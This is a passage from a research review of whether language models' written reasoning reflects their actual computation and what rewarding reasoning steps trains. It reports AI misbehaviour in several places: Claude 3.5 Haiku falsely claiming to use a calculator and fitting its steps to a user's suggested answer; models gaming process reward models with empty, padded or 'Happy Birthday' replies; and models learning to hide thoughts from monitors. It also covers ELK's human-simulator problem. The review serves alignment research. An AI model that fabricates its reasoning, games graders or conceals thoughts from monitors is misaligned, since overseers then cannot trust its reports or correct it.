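Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the steps but kept them relevant. They shuffled the tokens in the first part of each solution, which made that part unreadable but kept the right names and numbers. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy hardly changed, even on the longest problems. With 30% scrambled, the network still got 75% of fifteen-operation problems right, compared with 25% for the network trained without steps. None of these networks' solutions passed the checker. The content of the steps mattered, but the network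 could benefit from it even in a form that any step grader would reject.

Written steps can be useful for training even when some of them are wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers could improve reasoning more than training on correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the model being trained would write itself, and to many of the individual steps being right. These results fit well with the middle position taken in *State over Tokens* (2025), that written steps are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of it.

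### After imitation, a reward

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, measured the effects of imitation and reward separately. They inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions, such as multiplying where the problem calls for division, and carried each error through the rest of the solution. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate the solutions. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted solutions rose from 0% to 100%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

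They then rewarded the models for correct final answers, and accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of how corrupted the earlier training had been. A model that had imitated just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.3%. A model trained with the same reward but no prior imitation reached only 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn the form of a solution from imitation, then develop reasoning that works through training with the reward.

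A network that learned good steps by imitation can also write fewer of them once it is rewarded only for answers. In the mazes with loops, the share of correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81% to 43% as accuracy rose. In the mazes without loops, it stayed near 98%, even though the reward ignored the logs there too. A reward that graded every entry would presumably have kept more of the logs valid. But the networks with swapped logs found their paths without a valid log, so a network could learn to write a valid log for the grader and still find its path in some other way.

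## Whether written steps carry the computation

The same written step can come from quite different computations, as Lindsey and colleagues found when they looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote short solutions before its answers. In one problem, Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root is 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and answered 4. Features for the square root of 64 were active when it wrote 0.8, so this step matched a computation the model had carried out.

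The next problem replaced the square root with the cosine of a large number, a calculation Haiku cannot do. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and stated a value. Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of a cosine calculation, and the value appears to have been a guess. In a third version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku then gave the cosine as 0.8. Inside the network, it had worked backward from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8.

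A grader with a calculator could reject a step that gives the wrong value for a cosine. But if a user suggests the right answer and the model works backwards from it, the steps can all be true, and the grader cannot tell from the text which way the model worked.

Researchers test whether a model uses a written step to reach its answer. They cut the reasoning short, corrupt a step, block the model's attention to it, or look for the answer in the activations before the model writes it.

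### Answers that come before the steps

A researcher can test whether a model needs its later steps by stopping it partway through its working and making it answer at once. If it gives the same answer it would have given at the end, it did not need the remaining text to get there. That text may still have been useful, because a model that already has the right answer can use later steps to check it, and might have changed its answer if the check had failed. On multiple-choice questions, some early answers will also be right by luck.

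A probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, can detect the answer without interrupting the model. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the answer, but the model may not be using it yet.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests, probes and forced early answers, to two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For comparison, another language model read the text so far and had to either name the answer the text had reached or reply that it was too early to tell. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes and forced early answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together.

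Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how steeply a probe's accuracy and a text reader's accuracy rose over the course of the text. If the probe were right 90% of the time throughout, while the text reader's accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 90%, the difference would be about 0.8. If both rose at the same rate, it would be zero.

| Model | Questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
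|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easier (MMLU-Redux) | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Harder (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | Easier (MMLU-Redux) | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | Harder (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the mismatch almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1, but about half of it remains for GPT-OSS. Stopping the models once a probe was confident shortened their text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

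One model can need written steps for a question that another answers without them. A probe could read the answers to the easier questions almost immediately in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from it, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the text.

Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident of its answer. This differs from writing canonical steps in place of the internal method. A model that recalls a fact has little method to report, and people who write out solutions also tend to leave the conclusion until the end. The hesitations in the text were also mostly real, because models backtracked or reconsidered almost always in responses where the probe's reading had also shifted a great deal.

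### Changing a step

Researchers usually corrupt a step by altering a number in it, then check whether the answer changes. If it does, the altered step influenced it. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the edited text may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the model's response to it could be a poor guide to how the model normally works.

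An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a model that answered 12 for the square root of 144 even after researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from its working. The model may have ignored that step, or it may have had another way to reach 12 without it. Models can also correct errors without saying so. In another of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13.

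Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed a score that allows for more than one route to an answer. Write s for a step, C for all the steps before it, and s′ and C′ for versions with slightly altered numbers. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer when a cue makes it answer immediately after s. The score is

½ ( |f(C, s) − f(C, s′)| + |f(C′, s) − f(C′, s′)| )

The first term is the ordinary corruption test. The second measures whether the step still matters when the steps before it are wrong. Suppose a model works out that 47 + 38 = 85, then adds the numbers again in a different order as a check. Altering the check may have no effect, because the model can still read the first 85. But if someone changes the first result to 84, a model that uses its check should still answer 85, and the second term will be high.

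Zhao and colleagues applied the score to problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. A Qwen-2.5 model's steps averaged around 0.03, with 6.4% above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Even when the model was checking its own work, about 12% of steps scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most steps in a chain of thought have little effect, and call such steps decorative.

The figures probably overstate how much of the text is decorative. The cue prompts the model for its final answer right after each step, so an early step whose result becomes useful only twenty lines later can score close to zero, because the model cannot answer yet with or without it. Later steps did score higher on average. A step that matters in only one of the two tests also cannot score above 0.5, however much the model depends on it.

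Zhao and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that harder problems lead to more faithful reasoning. This seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*, but the two studies measured different things. A model may need its text as a whole to solve a hard problem even if it could do without most of the individual lines.

These tests also can't show how the model arrived at a step, only whether the answer depends on it. If someone had changed Haiku's guessed cosine before Haiku multiplied it by 5, the answer would probably have changed too. The guess would then count as load-bearing, even though Haiku had not calculated it.

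### Carries in written addition

Addition is a good subject for these tests because anyone can work out what the intermediate results should be. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Olmo is an open model whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate example responses. The second trains it on pairs of responses, one of which a judge model preferred. The third is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that can be verified.

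Dalton trained probes on the first-stage and final models to read the carry into and out of each column. The probes worked about equally well on the two models, both before the model had written anything and partway through its working. This does not show that either model adds by carrying. Whether 47 + 38 needs a carry depends only on whether 7 and 8 add up to at least 10, so a probe might find the carry in any network that represents the sizes of those digits, however the network adds.

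To find out whether the models use this information, Dalton tried to switch a carry from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, choosing sums where this should change only one digit of the answer. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not work. Dalton then used a method that learns which part of the activations to swap between two sums with opposite carries. This produced exactly the predicted answer for one of 64 pairs in the first-stage model and eight of 64 in the final one. Replacing all the activations in one layer for the eight tokens before the column did not produce the predicted answer for any of another 64 pairs.

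Similar swaps had worked in Satariyan and colleagues' small multiplication networks, at least for one column. Dalton's interventions on Olmo may have failed because the model represents carries in a form they could not isolate, or because it does not use carries at all when it computes internally.

Dalton gave the working written by models from three stages of training to all three models, which then only had to give a final answer. Every model did better with the final model's text than with text from either earlier stage, and the three did about equally well with any given text. Later training therefore seems to have improved the text more than the ability to use it. However, a model might have copied a result from the text, so the experiment does not show that it calculated anything from the steps.

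The final model was also the only one with a statistically significant gain in accuracy from writing out its own steps. On sums it completed both ways, it was right 6.2 percentage points more often with steps than when it gave only an answer. But this gain was not significantly different from the first-stage model's.

Dalton then blocked attention to individual steps. The step stays in the text, but later tokens cannot draw on it in any layer. Unlike corruption, this adds nothing false. Its effect on a fixed text can be measured as

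importance(i) = max( largest D(i → j) for any later step j, D(i → answer) )

where D is the average divergence per token between the model's predictions with and without access to step i. It is zero when blocking the step changes nothing. Steps that applied a carry or split a number into parts were more important in the second- and third-stage models than in the first. Repetitions of the problem and formatting mattered little in any of them.

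A model can have a high score without benefiting from the step, because a written step can preserve a mistake as well as a correct result. The second-stage model depended on carry steps about as much as the final model did, but its working did not improve its accuracy as much.

In another test, the models wrote their own continuations while the step stayed blocked. Blocking a line that adds a carried 1 changed the digit in that column hardly more often than blocking a random line. The line before it often states the same carry, so Dalton blocked both. Blocking both disrupted the final model significantly more than blocking a random pair of lines. It also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not fully explain the disruption.

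Testing lines one at a time would have classed the carry as decorative. Dalton concludes that a statement can contribute to the reasoning even if it is dispensable by itself, which is another reason to treat low scores for single steps with caution.

The final stage of training rewards answers, so the text apparently became more useful without anyone grading the carries. But the stages also differed in their data and other settings, so the reward may not be the cause. The results come from one family of models, and the change between stages was weaker for steps about borrowing in subtraction.

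### Necessary but incomplete

Some evidence suggests that models have to write out computations they cannot do silently. Dhoot gave eleven models questions with hints added, repeating an earlier experiment. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint required computation, they had to write the computation out to use it.

A model can need its written steps and still leave out something that shaped its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a medical diagnosis. A model might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass, so the age might never appear in the text.

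They tested for this by giving models the same cases with and without a particular fact, such as the patient's sex. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses when the model has the fact and p₀ the share when it does not. Among the correct diagnoses made with the fact, at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

must have depended on it. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the minimum is 20%.

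Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning, to exclude answers it could have had from the beginning. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers expect a factor to become visible in the text if a model has to spend many consecutive forward passes on it, but they have not tested this.

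A process reward model could correctly give full marks to every line of the unit conversion. It could not score the influence of the patient's sex, because no line states that influence.

### Models that write less

Newer models may need written steps for fewer problems. OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026). One factor is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from very large amounts of text. The usual measure is perplexity,

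exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens before seeing it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with better reasoning when a model writes no steps, and that some changes in architecture help too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable.

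In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the forum writer draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and wants all leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models. The effect of architecture is more disputed. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so fits more serial computation between written tokens. But The Stack, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was confident that architectural changes had not made Astra's chains of thought less revealing. The site also quoted OpenAI as finding that Astra more often produces empty or nearly empty chains of thought.

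When a step grader's reward improves a written step, it can also improve the computation that follows, provided the model needs its text to solve the problem. If the model already has the answer, the reward mainly changes how it writes.

Astra's scores showed that the strongest models no longer need written steps for most school mathematics, so rewarding those steps would mainly affect what the models write, not how they solve the problems. Developers could still train models to avoid steps that don't contribute to the answer, but the shorter text would not necessarily describe more accurately how the model reached it.

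### How much the mismatch matters

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it against the model's computation. They ask for a causal abstraction that gets the important causes right, not a transcript of everything in the network. The answer must depend on the written steps, and the text must include every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but apply this requirement less strictly because an accurate account of bad reasoning would contain mistakes.

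One study used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. It found that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took a more favourable view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It treats the chain of thought as a tool, so an observer can learn from how the model uses it even if the text does not give the true reasons for the answer. When METR gave models clues that took real work to decode, the models almost always wrote out the decoding in their chain of thought.

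Much of the evidence for unfaithful text comes from tests that plant an answer in the prompt as a hint and check whether the model says it used it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that such tests confuse unfaithful text with incomplete text. Any short account of a computation spread across a large network has to leave things out. In their experiments, many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and models mentioned hints more often when they could write more. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

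People disagree partly because they use the text for different purposes. METR wants to know whether developers can catch a model doing something wrong, and one revealing line may be enough for that. But if approving the steps in process supervision is supposed to mean approving the method, a grader would have to know that those steps produced the answer and that the text left out nothing important.

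An explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was false, but if it had written only that the answer had to end in 5, its explanation would have been true, though incomplete. Barez and colleagues class the explanation Haiku actually gave as "lossy, not false", which seems too generous. Incomplete explanations can still do harm. If the patient's sex influenced a diagnosis but the text never mentions it, every line can be true and still mislead a doctor about what decided the diagnosis.

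### When the method matters

Checking a formal proof does not require knowing how a model found it. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference against fixed rules. If they all pass, the theorem follows from its assumptions, whether the model derived, remembered or guessed the proof. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The written steps are what is being checked, so they do not have to describe anything inside the network. The same is true of a path through a maze, which a program can check square by square.

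A model's method starts to matter when people want to rely on the model for inputs they have not tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, became unreliable at month arithmetic when the total exceeded 12. An explanation that the model counts around the calendar would have given no reason to expect this. Someone who knew that the model first adds and then converts the total into a month would have had reason to test the conversion separately.

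The same problem arises in medicine. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. Some researchers defend this kind of explanation because a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis. That may be good enough for the current patient, but it is little evidence that the model will diagnose the next patient correctly, since that patient might resemble the wrong case in the training data. Barez and colleagues warn that systematic errors could go unnoticed.

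Process supervision is harder still when nobody can check the answer, and Ought proposed it partly for such cases. When a model forecasts a vaccine's effects over several decades, a grader can judge only the written steps. But the forecast also depends on which evidence the model includes and how much weight it gives each piece, and the model may have settled both before writing the first step. This would not matter if the steps formed a complete argument, as they do in a formal proof.

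## What a reward on written steps selects

A step grader works only from the problem and the written solution. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model writes solution y to problem x, and R(x, y) for the grader's score. The model's expected reward on that problem is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y), summed over every possible solution y

If two models assign the same probability to each written solution, they earn the same expected reward, even if one adds by rotating angles and the other by carrying. This holds whether the grader is a process reward model or a human expert with unlimited time.

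Practical training methods add more terms, but these come from text too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, write out the objective for a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of solutions to each problem, 16 in their experiments, and gives solution i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of a reference model. Two models with the same text probabilities score the same on all of this. The objective therefore cannot prefer a model that reports its method to one that writes the same words while doing something else.

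### What the reward leaves open

Equal rewards do not guarantee equal training. Each update follows the gradient

∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor measures how each weight affects the probability of a solution, which depends on the network's internals. Suppose a single weight θ controls how likely a network is to write the canonical solution, with log-odds of θ in one network and 2θ in another. When both networks write that solution equally often, they earn the same reward, but the same update rule moves the log-odds four times as far in the second network. If several kinds of text score well, differences like this could determine which one training reaches first.

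Canonical text is probably easier for a model to learn than accurate descriptions of its own method. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes writes, and language models are trained on a great many worked sums but very few descriptions of their own activations. If a model described its method accurately once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 solutions would contain such a description. Even a grader that scored these descriptions highly would rarely receive one.

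Limited capacity could instead favour a model that uses the steps it writes. A model that writes textbook steps without using them needs one mechanism to find the answer and another to compose the steps. To write "3 + 5 = 8", it needs a way to produce the 8. Once it can do that, training might remove the redundant method and leave the model solving the problem as written. Something similar happened in Nanda and colleagues' small network, which lost its memorised answers under weight decay once it could compute them using rotations.

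In a language model, the saving may be too small to matter. Only 28 neurons did most of the addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already learned both to add in its own way and to explain column addition, so a step reward would not have had to train a new ability. A model can also write its steps to fit an answer it already has, as Haiku did when it worked backwards from a user's suggestion.

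A reward can change text that it doesn't score, because all of a model's text comes from the same weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that patterns a reward model scored highly in final responses also appeared in the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The paper suggests that this happens because the reasoning is part of the context for the response. A reward on written steps could therefore also have effects beyond those steps, although this result concerns wording habits, not calculation methods.

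A comment on the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)* disputes the assumption that if a reward misgrades some cases, training will select a model that exploits the mistakes. The commenter argues that reward strengthens particular circuits, so an imperfect grader might still strengthen a circuit for honest reporting. This argument is reasonable for a model that already reports its method, since rewarding its text could reinforce whatever produced that text. It is less reassuring for a model that starts with textbook explanations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also found that standard reinforcement learning can raise reward while the written reasoning omits shortcuts the model uses.

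### Three ways to grade 3 + 5

A small example shows when these differences matter. Suppose a language model works out 3 + 5 modulo 7 by rotation and always gets 1. It writes one of two solutions:

- **Canonical solution:** 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1.
- **Accurate report:** 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Together they make 411.4 degrees. Taking off a full turn leaves 51.4 degrees, which is the mark for 1.

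The report is simplified, because it describes one circle and a real network would use several. All the scores and probabilities below are invented.

Let p be the probability that the model writes the canonical solution, and let R_C and R_A be the scores for the canonical solution and the accurate report. The expected reward is

J = p R_C + (1 − p) R_A

If z is the log-odds of the canonical solution, so that p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the gradient is

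dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(R_C − R_A)

A positive gradient makes the canonical solution more likely. The table starts with p = 0.5.

| Case | R_C | R_A | Expected reward | Gradient | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader favours familiar steps | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.15 | The text |
| Grader accepts any valid derivation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Nothing |
| Grader favours familiar steps, and the steps are load-bearing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.15 | The text and the method |

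**A grader that favours familiar steps trains the model to write steps it doesn't use.** If each update adds the gradient to z, the probability of the canonical solution rises from 50% to 53.7% after one update and 89% after 20. The model still uses rotation throughout, and its answer is always 1. The share of its solutions that accurately describe its method falls from half before training to about one in nine after 20 updates.

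**A grader that accepts any valid derivation neither rewards nor penalizes reporting the real method.** Both solutions earn 0.9, so the expected update is zero. In GRPO, every solution in the group has the same reward and therefore no advantage. If imitating human text has led the model to write the canonical solution 99% of the time, it will keep writing it at that rate.

This tolerance doesn't reward accuracy even when a model writes about angles. A second model might actually add the numbers and subtract 7.

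| Internal method | Written solution | Accurate? | Score if grader favours familiar steps | Score if grader accepts any valid derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Canonical | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rotation | Angles | Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Add, then subtract 7 | Canonical | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Add, then subtract 7 | Angles | No | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The grader that favours familiar steps happens to reward accuracy in the second model, because that model's method is the familiar one.

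**When the model relies on its written steps, rewarding them shapes its method.** Suppose the model now has to read its own text to finish the problem. If it writes "3 + 5 = 8", later forward passes read the 8 and subtract 7. If it writes the angles, they read the angles and subtract a full turn. Either text then accurately reports the model's method. The gradient is still +0.15, but making the canonical solution more likely now also makes the model more likely to use the method the grader approves of, as supporters of process supervision hoped.

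A reward can also affect whether steps become load-bearing. Suppose the model always writes the canonical lines but can take its final answer either from those lines or from its internal rotation. Reading the lines gives the right answer 95% of the time and rotation only 60%. The grader gives 0.9 to a solution with the right answer and 0 to one with the wrong answer. If the model reads its lines with probability q, its expected reward is

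0.9 × (0.95q + 0.60(1 − q))

At q = 0.5 this is about 0.70, and the gradient for the log-odds of reading the lines is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.35, or about +0.08. Training therefore makes the model rely more on its text. If rotation were also right 95% of the time, the gradient would be zero, because the choice would not affect anything the grader could score.

Rewarding written steps therefore does little to make a model use them on sums it can already do without them. Where the steps do help, rewarding only final answers would also make the model use them, and rewarding the steps additionally influences which lines it writes.

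Even load-bearing steps describe only the larger operations, since the model could still produce the 8 in "3 + 5 = 8" by rotation.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions could let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video would still look fine. The predictor's internal state should reflect the tampering, because that is why the camera will show a diamond. The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

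People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool a person. If the people labeling the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower training loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

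A model that reports its internal method resembles the direct translator, and one that writes the working a person would expect resembles the human simulator. Grading that accepts any valid derivation rewards both equally. Grading that favours familiar steps resembles labelling with mistakes, because an accurate report of an unfamiliar method loses marks and training pushes the model towards the expected working. The problems also differ in how an answer can be checked. Someone could settle the question about the diamond by opening the vault, but they would have to look inside the network to check a report of an internal method.

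Christiano and colleagues searched for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker tries to describe a coherent case in which training would still produce a human simulator. The researchers first tried better training data, then penalties on features of the reporter other than its answers.

| Proposal | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
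|---|---|---|
| Have a person secretly plan the tampering and label the result | The planner knows things an observer would miss | The simulator reasons better than the observer but still uses only human concepts |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People can label harder cases correctly | Ordinary training may find some knowledge far more cheaply than assisted science can |
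| Have people adopt the model of the world that predicts best | Labels could draw on what the predictor knows | The best model may have nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complexity | The simulator must contain a whole model of human beliefs | For a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
| Penalise computing time | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
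| Penalise use of the predictor's late results | The simulator needs the forecast video, which comes last | The predictor may settle what a person will believe before it settles what is true |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translation should fit only one predictor | The simulator checks for its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | Simulated beliefs may not fit together | The simulator learns to pass the consistency checks |

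They considered the penalty on computing time more promising than most of the others, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has to do anyway. They could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would make this advantage decisive.

Penalties on complexity and time look unhelpful for school arithmetic. They are meant to discourage a model from simulating a person's reasoning, on the assumption that this takes a large or slow computation. But simulating a person who works out 3 + 5 modulo 7 takes only one addition and one subtraction. Translating the model's real method would require turning activity at several frequencies into sentences about angles, so the penalties might favour simulation instead. They could be more useful in subjects where human reasoning is long and hard to imitate.

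ARC then held a competition for better ideas, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, even if the video looks the same. A human simulator could satisfy this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would find plausible. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task. A reporter could then hide useful information in answers to questions that people cannot check.

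A third proposal was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, in the hope that the reporters would stay honest through each small change. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor could develop a completely new way of representing the world, and that learning to translate it might be harder than adding a human simulator for that part alone. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others. A similar mixture seems possible in a model that learns new internal methods during training, since its old explanations would still score well.

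ARC wanted a method that would work no matter how training shaped the network, so one coherent counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. The counterexamples do not show that training usually produces human simulators. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

### Models trained against step scorers

Several research groups have trained models with step scores as the reward and studied what the models learned to write. *Reward Under Attack*, from March 2026, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, rewarding it for PRM scores but not for correct answers. The paper reports PRM scores above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. It tested two PRMs, which failed in different ways.

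The first was a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success. The reward, which was its score for the last step, rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. They used problems from the 2025 competition, which had not been part of the training. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, and rephrasing cut the trained model's score to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

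(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.43

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that reasoning improved, since almost none of the training answers were right. Rephrasing had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the project's earlier tests, which used a larger Skywork PRM. A scorer can therefore seem insensitive to style on ordinary text and still reward style once a model trains against it.

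The second PRM, from Qwen, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score it gave any step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. By then, the model answered every problem with one sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so there was no wrong step for the PRM to penalize.

These runs were a severe test. The model was so small that it could solve very few AIME problems before training, so there was little correct work to reinforce. Larger models and easier problems have given better results, though often only temporarily.

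Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of the trouble to adding up the step scores. When a reinforcement learning method credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow, a model can gain by writing more of whatever scores well. In an invented example, a solution with three planning steps that score 0.8 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.6 totals 1.8, although it fails. Cheng and colleagues instead valued a solution by its worst step, which would give this one −0.6.

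Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with two reward rules, one that summed the rewards for the written steps and one that used only the worst step's reward. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30, from 39.5 before training. With the worst-step rule, the best saved version reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding correct answers alone. But at training step 270 the model began to exploit this reward too, and the step rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

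Cheng and colleagues describe three degenerate patterns:

- **Thinking without solving.** The model wrote planning steps, which scored well, and never carried out the plan. Summed rewards encouraged this.
- **One enormous step.** One way of setting the baseline for comparison penalised solutions with more steps. The model responded by putting everything into a single very long step, so the PRM could no longer check the solution piece by piece.
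- **No steps at all.** The model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scored such text highly because it read from left to right and could not tell that no solution would follow.

Adding a reward for correct answers to the step rewards helped a great deal, even though the correct answers were known for only a tenth of the problems. The best version with both rewards reached 53.3. On problems with known answers, a reply such as "Happy Birthday" earns no reward for its answer.

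Other projects had similar problems. In experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, models trained with a PRM based on human step labels gave empty or very short replies after about 30 iterations. Models trained with their unsupervised PRM took longer to fail, but eventually shortened their solutions to one step. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested step scores on problems with images, both by adding the average step score to the reward for the answer and by rewarding steps individually. Both methods led to lower test accuracy than rewarding only the answer, and to shorter solutions. The paper attributes this partly to labels that give low scores to everything after a first mistake, which makes later steps look risky.

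Its remedy was to stop maximising the PRM's scores and use them only to detect sharp drops from one step to the next. A correct answer earns the full reward unless there is such a drop, which reduces it. A wrong answer earns nothing. This worked better than rewarding answers alone, apparently because the PRM could still detect fairly well where a solution went wrong, even when the size of its scores had become unreliable.

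Extra easy steps can raise an average score, so rewarding the average encourages models to pad their solutions. Rahman and colleagues saw models exploit step-averaged rewards both by adding steps and by using fewer.

But their main result supports step checking. Their best grader explains each step before judging it, then gives a verdict on the whole solution, which becomes the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on known answers. Rewards assigned by a coin flip brought no improvement. A reward based on checking steps can therefore improve a model's mathematics, at least when the grader also judges whether the whole solution is right.

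The closest parallel to performing may come from outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge responses and rewarded it when its written critiques resembled those of people. When the reward counted how many of the human points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A stricter measure of similarity worked at first, but after longer training the model kept repeating the same critique. Its process reward for matching human critiques rose while its reward for correct judgements fell.

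Penalising unwanted thoughts can also teach a model to hide them, because training reinforces whatever escapes the penalty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) observed this with penalties from a monitor.

### Gaming a scorer and performing a method

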